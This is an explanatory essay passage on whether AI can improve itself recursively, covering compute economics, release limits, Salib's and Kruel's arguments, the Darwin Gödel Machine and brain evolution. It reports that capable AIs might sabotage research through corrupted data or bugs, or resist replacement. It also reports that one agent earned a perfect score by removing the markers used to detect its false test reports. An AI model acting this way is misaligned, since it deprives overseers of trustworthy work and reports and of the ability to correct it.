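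The loop through the whole economy looks much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But AI may be more valuable than the companies' revenue suggests. Experiments measuring how much money people would accept to give up chatbots found that the benefit to users was substantially larger than that revenue. Companies could try to charge for more of that benefit, but competition makes this difficult.

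### Power, neighbors and the size of the economy

If OpenAI's $50 billion budget tripled every year, it would reach $4 trillion in four years and $109 trillion in seven, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy today. Cunningham and colleagues call this limit "running out of GDP". Spending can keep tripling for a few more years at most, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

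Computing power could still grow after spending levelled off, because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, so a constant budget would buy twice as much computing power after about two and a half years. With spending flat, progress would depend mainly on better algorithms, and therefore on how much research can speed up without many more chips, which is unsettled.

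Electricity and local consent may run short before money does. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and $85 billion worth canceled over three years. The $85 billion is more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, but it is spread over three years and many companies. Some of the projects may also have moved elsewhere, which would delay them but reduce total construction by less than the count suggests.

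Governments can interrupt the loop more abruptly. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it limited access to around 20 organizations that the US government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On the same day, the government let Anthropic offer Claude Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, two weeks after forcing the company to suspend a model. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. It released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9.

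Government limits that apply only to public releases delay revenue without necessarily slowing research. OpenAI's researchers were already using GPT-5.6 during internal testing, and the average active researcher's daily use, measured in output, was more than twice the highest level seen with GPT-5.5. Such limits could therefore weaken the economic loop while the software loop continues inside the company. If the limits lasted, though, the company would eventually have fewer chips for research because of the lost revenue.

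### Whether AI systems would want better successors

People make all of these decisions. If AI systems came to do most of the research, their own aims might matter too. Kruel argued that an AI capable of recursive self-improvement has to guarantee that its goals will survive the change. He concluded that explosive self-improvement won't be rational for an AI that can't prove they will.

Demanding a proof that a successor will keep the same goal is too strict. Suppose an AI can achieve 10 units of whatever it values, and a successor would achieve 100 if it kept the same goal but none if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile, on average, if it has more than a 10% chance of keeping the goal.

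Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems would still have good reason to refuse to improve themselves. Salib, a law professor, uses words like "want" and "fear" for systems that act as if they had goals, whether or not they have any inner life. Salib argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable system that people usually have to fear advanced AI. The more capable system can have any goal, and whatever that goal is, it will find resources and its own survival useful. If its goal differs from that of the AI that made it, it becomes a stronger rival to that AI.

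Salib argues that an AI would not necessarily avoid this by giving its successor the same training objective. In Salib's example, engineers reward a system for making paper clips. The system learns to make them by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a successor with exactly the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the reward, but for the first system, which values bending, the result is a disaster.

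Real systems make milder mistakes of this kind. Researchers trained one in a virtual world where keys were scarce, rewarding it only for opening chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The first system's learned goals are stored in billions of weights that nobody can yet read, so it can't simply copy them into a new system. It could make exact copies of itself, but a goal like "maximize the metal that I bend" would make each copy a competitor.

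According to Salib, whether an AI goes ahead with improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, understanding the danger, and aligning a successor with its own goals. The outcome depends mostly on which of the last two comes first. An AI that understands the danger before it can align a successor stops and works on alignment, while one that learns to align successors first never needs to stop.

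Salib expects AIs to understand the arguments about dangerous AI before they can improve AI or solve alignment, because most people can follow those arguments but few can improve AI and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

Events since 2024 don't fit this prediction well. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, including the danger of one AI to another. Its far more capable successors now do a growing share of the work of building their replacements, and the companies' reports on that work don't describe widespread refusals. Being able to explain the danger evidently doesn't give a system a motive to avoid it. Salib could answer that today's models are not yet independent agents with lasting goals, and that they don't decide whether to build a successor.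 His argument could then still apply to later systems, but it would be less relevant to how AI is used to build new models today.

Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* argues that an AI won't care about being turned off unless someone has programmed it to care. By the same reasoning, it needn't mind being replaced. This is less certain for modern systems, because training can give them goals that no one chose. But training also lets developers select against models that resist replacement, at least when the resistance is visible.

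An AI that does care about its goals could still improve itself in small, fairly safe steps. It could run on faster chips, use better tools, or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. It could also test each change and reverse any that went wrong, though a change of goals might go unnoticed until the new system no longer wanted to reverse it. Salib grants that better hardware is a lower-risk route, but warns that a large increase in speed alone might change how a system behaves. The safest steps probably bring the smallest gains, so caution could slow self-improvement without stopping it.

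Refusing may not protect the AI's goals either. If its developers will build a successor anyway, the AI has to compare a successor it helped shape with one it didn't. Salib recognizes this and suggests that capable systems might instead hold back human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. Such sabotage would seriously hinder a company that left most of its research to AI, because it would waste money and chips. It would also give people a strong reason to shut the agents down.

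### Developers who go on and developers who wait

For now, people choose whether the next round happens. OpenAI wrote in September that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its models, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. Salib concedes that people could push AI beyond the human level themselves, or build narrow systems for AI research that are unaware of their own goals.

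In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune, who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, explains why a developer who takes the dangers seriously might continue. He expects the technology to do much more good than harm, for example by curing diseases, and thinks self-improving methods can help find weaknesses in AI systems. He also believes that someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, so careful people should be among those who do.

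Believing that recursive self-improvement is inevitable can help make it so, because a developer who believes this sees little point in stopping. Salib mentions a more hopeful possibility in a footnote. In a classic arms race, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. With AI, it may be best to build if everyone else builds, but to hold back if everyone else holds back. The difficulty then is trusting the others to hold back.

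Companies have sometimes delayed releases voluntarily. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by weeks. This is good evidence that a company will cancel a release for safety reasons, but weak evidence that it would accept a long delay while competitors continued.

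In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests a legal limit that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The effect of such a wait depends on how long the rounds already are. The table assumes that each round makes algorithms 1.73 times as efficient, as in the previous section's example.

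| Length of a round | Yearly gain with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| One month | 729-fold | 9-fold | 5-fold |

The wait slows progress modestly at the slower pace but removes nearly all of the acceleration at the faster one. Because it sets a minimum length for each round, it also rules out unlimited growth in finite time. The table exaggerates the effect somewhat, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait and achieve more in each round. A company could also release a series of smaller improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". The rule would bind only the companies that the law covered, and the faster the loop could run without the wait, the more a company or country outside the law would gain by not waiting.

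## The argument that a higher level of intelligence can be found only by chance

Kruel thought recursive self-improvement could stall even if AI systems can do the research, each gain helps with the next, and the company has the chips, time and money it needs. Kruel argued that no search can aim at the next level of intelligence, with a level meaning a gap as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans.

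Kruel spread the argument over several texts, the fullest of which is a comment thread on LessWrong. The thread shares whole sentences with *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, and Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, confirms that XiXiDu was Kruel. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI can test a small improvement to itself and estimate what it is worth.
2. A whole level above its own is beyond anything the AI can conceive.
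3. The AI therefore can't know where the next level lies among all possible designs, what the search would cost, how long it would take or what success would be worth.
4. If the AI finds the next level at all, it does so by luck.
5. Many small improvements may never add up to a level.

Kruel's example of a small improvement is the difference between an average person and Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist famous for a record IQ score. If the argument is right, an AI could keep making such improvements for years and become excellent at its current level of intelligence without reaching a higher one.

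In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel wrote that intelligence and evolution both rely on "dumb luck" for real novelty. He compared intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the remaining discoveries may also lie further apart, so an intelligence explosion requires the reach to grow faster than the distances. This is much the same condition as a return to research above 1. Kruel thought it unreasonable to assume that the condition holds, but he had no measurements, and later estimates of the return for software fall both above and below 1.

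### The chimpanzee and the Babylonian

Kruel doubted that a chimpanzee would quickly reach human intelligence if its brain ran a million times faster, and asked why a human-level AI should then be able to reach the level above ours.

It is reasonable to doubt that a chimpanzee could reach a higher level of intelligence by fitting a million years of thinking into a shorter time. But the example shows only that speed isn't enough when the design of the mind stays the same. A chimpanzee can't alter its brain, test the altered version and keep it if it does better. AI companies do this with their models, and they increasingly use AI for the work.

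Kruel also imagined a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer, and doubted that he could discover modern science by computation alone, even with a full explanation of how his own mind worked. In the comment thread, Kruel asked whether the Babylonian would come up with place-value notation in a few days, but Babylonian scribes already used it, in base 60. Quantum physics is a better example, because it developed from measurements that thinking could not have replaced.

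However, the gap between the Babylonian and a modern physicist isn't a difference in level, in Kruel's sense. Human brains have hardly changed in 4,000 years, so people at the same level of intelligence closed the gap by accumulating knowledge and building instruments. At a million times the speed, 4,000 years would pass in a day and a half. Kruel accepted that speeding up the entire Babylonian world would bring some discoveries sooner, but asked how much sooner they would come if experiments still took as long. That is a good question about how experiments affect the length of each round, but it has little to do with whether a higher level can be found only by chance.

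### Recognizing a mind that nobody understands

Kruel argued that no intelligence can easily verify the workings of one a level above it. Machine learning doesn't require such verification. Developers train a model whose billions of weights they can't interpret, test it, and keep it if it scores better than the last one. Similarly, a beginner who loses every game to two chess programs can still find out which is stronger by having them play each other.

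The test has to be able to reveal a higher level of intelligence. If today's best model already answers every question correctly, a far better mind would get the same score. Measures without a natural maximum, such as how much compute a new training method saves, avoid this problem. A chimpanzee that couldn't write an algebra exam could still notice that one of its neighbors always gets the food. A higher level is much harder to recognize when its benefits take years to appear, or when only a better mind could see that a result is valuable.

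Kruel has a stronger case about whether the effort the search will take can be estimated in advance. A commenter in the thread objected that people can always assign a probability, even without a clue, but such a guess can be almost worthless. If every one of n tries has failed, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per try is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the chance could be one in 400 or one in 400 billion.

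A company may not have to make this estimate, though. It already pays for thousands of experiments because it expects the small improvements they produce to be worth the cost, and one of those experiments might produce a much larger improvement. The company can therefore search for the next level without funding a separate search.

### Whether small gains add up

Suppose that reaching the next level of intelligence requires five changes to a system's design, with 100 options for each. If each correct choice raises the test score a little, a search can find them one at a time in at most 500 tries. If the score rises only when all five are correct, the search may have to try up to 10 billion combinations. Kruel's argument holds only if the search resembles the second case.

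Evolution has great trouble with such cases because each step has to be useful by itself or at least do no serious harm. Kruel conceded that intelligence has an advantage, since it can think ahead and get past intermediate steps that would stop evolution. An engineer can put up with a worse design for months because a theory predicts that the finished version will work.

Small gains have added up to a lot in AI so far. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025 AI systems matched the best high school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This progress came from larger training runs and many separate improvements in method.

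This is strong evidence that small gains can add up to a large improvement, but weaker evidence about what lies above the human level. Language models learned from a vast amount of human writing, which records what human-level intelligence produces, and nobody has any writing from the level above. Kruel wrote that unknown unknowns "are not signposted", and AI may have nothing like human writing to guide it to the next level.

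### Whether there are levels above ours

The argument also assumes that intelligence comes in levels. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether intelligences can be ranked on a single line. For example, AI in 2026 solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but judges its own research findings worse than an ordinary analyst does. If abilities improve separately, there may be no threshold that an AI has to cross by luck.

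Humans may already have crossed the last threshold of intelligence. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that the chimpanzee comparison is misleading, because we can understand any future intelligence in general terms, through physics, computation and game theory, while chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science to that extent. The LessWrong post *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that if our lead over other primates comes mostly from language, AI may be unable to make a similar jump, and might reach the level of genius but not godlike intelligence.

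Kruel had some sympathy for this view. He wrote in the thread that the existence of chimpanzees and humans doesn't prove that there is a level of intelligence as far above ours as ours is above that of chimpanzees. But if no such level exists, it can't be found by chance either, and the objection to an intelligence explosion is then that intelligence has a ceiling, rather than that higher levels are hard to find.

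AI limited to human-level intelligence could still have large effects. The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI as a revolutionary technology, because "we already have billions of humans". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that speed, easy copying and shared goals would be enough to transform the world. A million copies of an excellent researcher could greatly accelerate AI research without being smarter than the original, if they had enough chips for their experiments. Kruel's argument is therefore much more relevant to how intelligent self-improving AI can become than to whether its progress can accelerate for a while.

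### What "by chance" implies

Even if only luck can find the next level, that doesn't make it unreachable. If each try succeeds with probability p, and there are n independent tries a year, the average wait in years is

1 / (p × n)

If one try in a million succeeds, the average wait is a thousand years at a thousand tries a year, and one year at a million tries a year. The actual wait can differ greatly from the average. When the average is a thousand years, there is a 10% chance of success within the first century and a 5% chance that it takes more than three thousand years. Progress that depends on luck is therefore very hard to forecast, but it can be fast if there are enough tries.

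In *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, one commenter on Kruel's essay argued that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, and that further improvement could use the same method, but faster. Another reported the suggestion that a powerful enough intelligence could search every possible design and not need luck. That can't work, because even a 100-byte program has about 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Any practical search has to skip nearly all of the possibilities, so its success depends on how good the guesses are.

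The rarity of human intelligence among species is weak evidence about p, because species do not try to become intelligent, while researchers are trying to build intelligence. The writer Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, calls human intelligence a one-in-a-billion event because it appeared in one species out of more than a billion, but applies the resulting ceiling only to natural selection, not to machines.

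The cost of a try matters as much as how often it succeeds. The table below gives the average cost per success for three kinds of tries. The cheapest is one round of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code.

| One try | Cost of a try | Cost of a success at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a coding agent | $275 | $275,000 | $275 million |
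| A training run 1% the size of GPT-4.5's | $4 million | $4 billion | $4 trillion |
| A training run the size of GPT-4.5's | $400 million | $400 billion | $400 trillion |

A leading company could easily afford a search in which each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, if each try were only a change to an agent's code. If each try needed a full training run, the search would be unaffordable, because it would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year. Kruel's argument is therefore strongest if small experiments give no sign of a new level of intelligence.

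The search also needs a test to identify successes. Suppose that one try in a million succeeds and that the test wrongly passes one failure in a thousand. There are then about a thousand false alarms for every real success. If properly checking each false alarm costs $1 million, checking them all adds about $1 billion to the cost of finding one success.

Finally, the tries have to differ from each other. Kruel argued that important discoveries come from many people with different goals who follow many unpromising routes at once. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, couldn't have foreseen that films would use fractals to draw landscapes. Kruel thought a single AI with simple goals would lack this variety. If a company runs a million agents but 99% of them test ideas that the others have already tried, only 10,000 are testing something new. Copies of one model are quite likely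 to repeat each other in this way.

On the other hand, a successful design has to be found only once, because a company can copy it to all of its chips within days. If the new system then makes better guesses or runs cheaper experiments, the odds of finding the next level improve. Designs at that level may also be rarer. If they are ten times rarer but the new system can make a hundred times as many tries in the same time, the average wait falls by a factor of ten.

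### What machine search has found so far

Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, an early attempt at the kind of search that worried Kruel. It used rules of thumb to find interesting ideas and could apply the rules to each other to produce better ones. In 1981 and 1982 its fleets won the American championship of a space combat game. Lenat, who regularly sorted through its results, gave Eurisko about 40% of the credit for the first win and himself the rest.

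Eurisko then stalled. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later explained that random changes work well when the ideas are short and written in a language that suits them. A small change to a short mathematical definition often gives another meaningful definition, but a small change to a long rule usually gives nonsense. In the formula above, p fell sharply as the rules got more complex. Eurisko also had trouble identifying which rules were successful. One rule earned a top rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule had found something valuable. Lenat decided that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

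In 2011, Kruel asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from nothing but the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, starting with random moves and improving by playing about 44 million games against itself. After roughly four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, which contained decades of human chess knowledge. AlphaZero passed the human level without human games to guide it, and nothing unusual seems to have happened at that level.

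The example answers Kruel's question, but it supports only part of the case against his argument. Every game of chess ends with a clear result and takes almost no resources to play. The program also improved only at playing. People had designed its network and learning method, and those designs did not change during training.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-improvement because it changes the agent that does the improving. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues named it after a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Kruel thought that self-improvement would need proofs of this sort. The 2025 version uses tests instead. In each round, an agent proposes a change to its own code, and the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of all working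 versions, including poor ones, and any of them can be the starting point for a later attempt.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse. Some of the best agents descended from ancestors that had scored lower than their own parents, so the archive helped the search get past dead ends. The run cost about $22,000, or $275 a round.

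The improvements were ordinary, such as better tools for editing files and a step that generated several solutions and chose the best. The language model inside the agent never changed, which limited how much the agent could improve. In a related experiment, an agent that was supposed to stop falsely reporting that it had run its tests got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. Eurisko's search had also counted false successes as real ones forty years earlier.

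The Transformer is the best example of a large gain that nobody aimed at. The Google team that invented it in 2017 wanted better machine translation, and hardly anyone foresaw that the design would lead to systems that prove theorems. This supports Kruel's view of discovery. But the Transformer also beat the best translation systems right away, after three and a half days of training on eight chips, so its inventors could tell it was an improvement without knowing what it would lead to. Later comparisons show that small tests understated its advantage but still detected it.

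### The mathematics of 2026

In 2012, Kruel illustrated how slow discovery can be by noting that Fermat's Last Theorem took almost four hundred years to prove. He thought that an AI able to make itself smart enough to prove theorems that no human could would be close to magic. Mathematics has since become the field in which AI has made the most discoveries. According to djbinder, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

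Computing is cheap enough for a search with modest odds of success. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about one for every 17 problems tried. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

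Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, whereas a machine that tried cases blindly would mostly find counterexamples, since a single case is enough to refute a general claim. In djbinder's analysis of the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The models mostly found arguments that cover every case, which takes more than happening on the right example.

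Mathematicians also saw new ideas in the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credited the OpenAI papers with "clever new ideas" that people could use elsewhere once they understood them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer said he found one of his favorite techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. The model had reused a known idea, but in places where Sauer had not thought to apply it, and a great deal of human discovery works the same way.

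The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears directly on whether a mind can verify what it doesn't understand. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released it without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People can't read it (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026), but a simple program with no understanding of number theory can confirm each step.

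These results are only partial evidence about finding a new kind of mind. People had stated the problems exactly, often long ago, so the models had a precise goal, but nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a mind to be one level above ours. Alpöge also chose the direction of the search by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, although Claude then went far beyond him. Even a proof that people failed to find for 167 years may require only more patience and knowledge than any person has, rather than a different kind of intelligence.

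Choosing what to look for is a separate skill, and there is much less evidence that models have it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark that uses mathematicians' opinions to sort unsolved problems by significance, so people still decide which discoveries would matter. On Epoch AI's own research tasks, which are less precisely defined, models reused existing ideas. A search that reuses ideas makes far fewer distinct attempts than one would expect from its budget.

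An AI system could provide more direct evidence by inventing something as important for AI as the Transformer, without people choosing the direction. No company had reported such an invention by early December 2026. The closest example was Codex, which OpenAI's researchers credited with helping with key insights.

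## What the divergence of humans and chimpanzees shows

Kruel measured levels of intelligence by the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and both sides of the debate use that gap as evidence. Sceptics think evolution made the leap by luck, while proponents of an intelligence explosion think it proves that small changes to a brain can bring enormous gains. The biology supports parts of both views, but it is a single case, and nobody would be here to study it if it had turned out differently.

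### How human brains changed

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the human and chimpanzee lineages separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest members of the human lineage had brains of around 350 ml. Average brain size reached 1,499 ml in our species late in the Old Stone Age and has shrunk somewhat since.

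Researchers disagree about how smoothly hominin brains grew. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 fossils and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead finds long periods without change. In both accounts the growth took millions of years and involved several species, so neither supports a single large jump in brain size.

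The human brain is also what one would expect of a very large primate brain, and only its total number of neurons is remarkable. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, reports that the human brain has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in reasoning and language, to neurons in the rest of the brain.

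*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives 16.3 billion neurons for the human cortex and about 8 billion for the chimpanzee's. An elephant has far more neurons than a human or a chimpanzee, but most of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, with 251 billion in the cerebellum and about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

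Human intelligence therefore didn't require a new kind of brain, or even ten times as many neurons. But chimpanzees have 4.7 times as many cortical neurons as macaques, which have about 1.7 billion, while humans have only twice as many as chimpanzees. Either doubling the number of neurons matters much more at some brain sizes than at others, or much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from something other than the number of neurons.

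### Mutation is chance, selection is not

Some of the genetic changes behind the larger cortex are known. *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026) describes how partial copies of the gene NOTCH2 produced a family of human-specific genes, NOTCH2NL, which keep the cells that produce cortical neurons dividing for longer before they mature. Another human-specific gene, ARHGAP11B, arose about 5 million years ago, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. When researchers made mouse embryos produce large amounts of its protein, their normally smooth cortex formed folds.

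The number of copies matters in living people too. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that 72% of people who lack a stretch of chromosome 1 have unusually small heads, and 42% of those with an extra copy have unusually large ones. That stretch contains NOTCH2NL, but also many other genes. A few copying errors can evidently change brain size substantially. It is much less clear whether such errors explain most of the human expansion, because the cortex also grew nearly fivefold between macaques and chimpanzees without any human-specific genes. Egyes and Gokhman say that the changes that enabled the expansion, and the selection that preserved them, "remain poorly understood".

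Mutations arise from random copying errors, but chance plays a much smaller part in what happens to them afterwards. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the standard formulas in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A mutation that raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For example, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading, which would take about 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

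A single useful mutation will therefore probably disappear, but if it occurs 50 times, the chance that at least one copy spreads is 95%. Luck determines how long a useful mutation takes to appear, but if it keeps occurring, selection makes its spread close to certain. Some of the relevant mutations do seem to recur. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* finds that the NOTCH2NL gene family most likely expanded separately in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas.

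Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years each, enough for more than 270 such changes one after another, and selection can work on many at once. So in the only case anyone can examine, small steps did add up to a new level of intelligence, which Kruel thought might never happen. Paths of useful small steps may still be rare, and our ancestors may have happened to be at the start of one.

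### Returns to bigger brains

Yudkowsky tries to learn more from the fossils by weighing the benefits of a larger brain against the energy it uses. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with only 19%. If more thinking would bring few extra benefits, natural selection should favor a smaller brain that does the same amount of thinking. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better "algorithms" in the brain made additional brain tissue more valuable.

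The timing also seems to count against steeply rising difficulty. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a roughly ape-sized brain, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If the second stage had been ten times as hard, it should have taken 32 million years at the same rate of progress.

However, the rate of progress may not have been the same. Once our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting each other, selection probably acted on brains much more strongly than before. Yudkowsky accepts this but replies that evolution would have stalled if each new mutation had brought only a tiny advantage, because such mutations rarely spread.

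That reply is about reproductive advantage, which can be large even when the gain in intelligence is small. If the cleverest member of a group gets most of the mates, being slightly cleverer than a rival leads to far more offspring. An equally small gain would help an AI much less in finding a better training method, because success there depends on how hard the problem is rather than on outdoing a rival. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could inflate the returns to intelligence in this way, but considers it a strained explanation for the whole record of human evolution.

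The argument is good evidence against the claim that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. But it doesn't quantify the return to research, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, or show that returns stayed high. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and ours have recently shrunk. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

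### How much of the gap is culture

No one could build a telescope alone, from raw materials and without instruction. Much of what separates us from chimpanzees is knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, so the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee brain may be much smaller than the difference between the two species' achievements.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a gesture, the children succeeded about twice as often as the apes. This fits the idea that humans start with a special talent for learning from others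 and gain most of their other advantages through it. The study is weaker evidence about adults, because children's brains keep developing long after that age. The apes also had to learn from a member of another species, which may have lowered their scores on the social tasks.

Chimpanzees can learn from each other too. Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics* describes an experiment by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues in Zambia. The researchers gave two groups of chimpanzees a box of peanuts that opened only if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and two months later 14 of the 66 other chimpanzees could open the box. Each of the 14 had watched a successful attempt at least nine times.

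So chimpanzees can acquire a skill they don't invent for themselves, and the ability to copy doesn't cleanly separate them from humans. But people had to supply the solution, and about four fifths of the animals never learned it. Van Leeuwen thinks the difference may lie elsewhere, and notes that humans are much more inclined to learn from others, even when a behaviour has no obvious purpose.

A small difference in how well a species passes on knowledge can have very large effects. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful things and passes on a share q of everything it knows. Its stock of knowledge settles at

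10 / (1 − q)

The stock levels off at 20 if q is 0.5, at 100 if q is 0.9, and at 1,000 if q is 0.99. If q is 1, nothing is lost and the stock grows forever. A species whose q rises from 0.9 to 1 might eventually reach the Moon without any individual becoming better at discovering things. But this can happen only once, because transmission can't improve further when q is already 1. Progress then depends on how much each generation discovers.

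If culture explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, AI has already made most of this gain. A language model learns from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it starts with much of the knowledge humanity has accumulated. It can't get the same benefit again by learning more carefully from the same text. The gap would then be a poor guide to how much a better AI design could achieve.

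Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only just over the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, and a student may need ten years to learn what a teacher already knows, whereas AI systems could copy a complete skill from one machine to another. He also asks why such large gains followed printing if speech had been the decisive step. These are good reasons to expect further gains from sharing knowledge, but they don't establish that those gains would be as large as the first one, since AI systems with perfect communication would still have to discover things that nobody knows.

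Culture and brains also probably can't be separated. A chimpanzee couldn't become a scholar through access to a university library, and an untaught human child wouldn't invent algebra. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the two developed together, with useful knowledge favoring brains that could learn it and better learners accumulating more knowledge. Püschel and colleagues find that accelerating brain growth is consistent with such feedback.

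In Henrich's account, luck played a part. A large brain uses a lot of energy and isn't very useful until there is plenty to learn, which requires animals that already have large brains. Henrich speculates that living on the ground helped our ancestors past this obstacle by freeing their hands and bringing them together in larger groups. The process may therefore have needed luck to start but not to continue. An AI research loop could be similar, except that companies deliberately pay for the unprofitable early stage.

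### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered another explanation for the apparent jump. He argued that for most of their history, our ancestors gained little from being good at technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so evolution did little to improve those abilities. When those abilities began to matter, many easy improvements were still available, like the low apples on an unpicked tree in the apple-picking model.

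AI developers, unlike evolution, have been trying to make useful systems all along. If there is an easy way to make a model better at programming, someone will probably find it while models are still mediocre programmers. Christiano therefore expected AI to improve quickly but without a jump like the one from apes to humans.

This is a strong objection to using human evolution to forecast a sudden leap in AI. But it doesn't imply a limit on how far AI can eventually go, and it assumes that developers have been optimizing for the abilities that matter, which they haven't always done. For years they trained language models mainly to predict text, and only later put much computing power into training them to reason. Research judgement may be another neglected ability. If companies have only recently begun to train for it, it could still improve quickly.

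### Why our own existence is weak evidence

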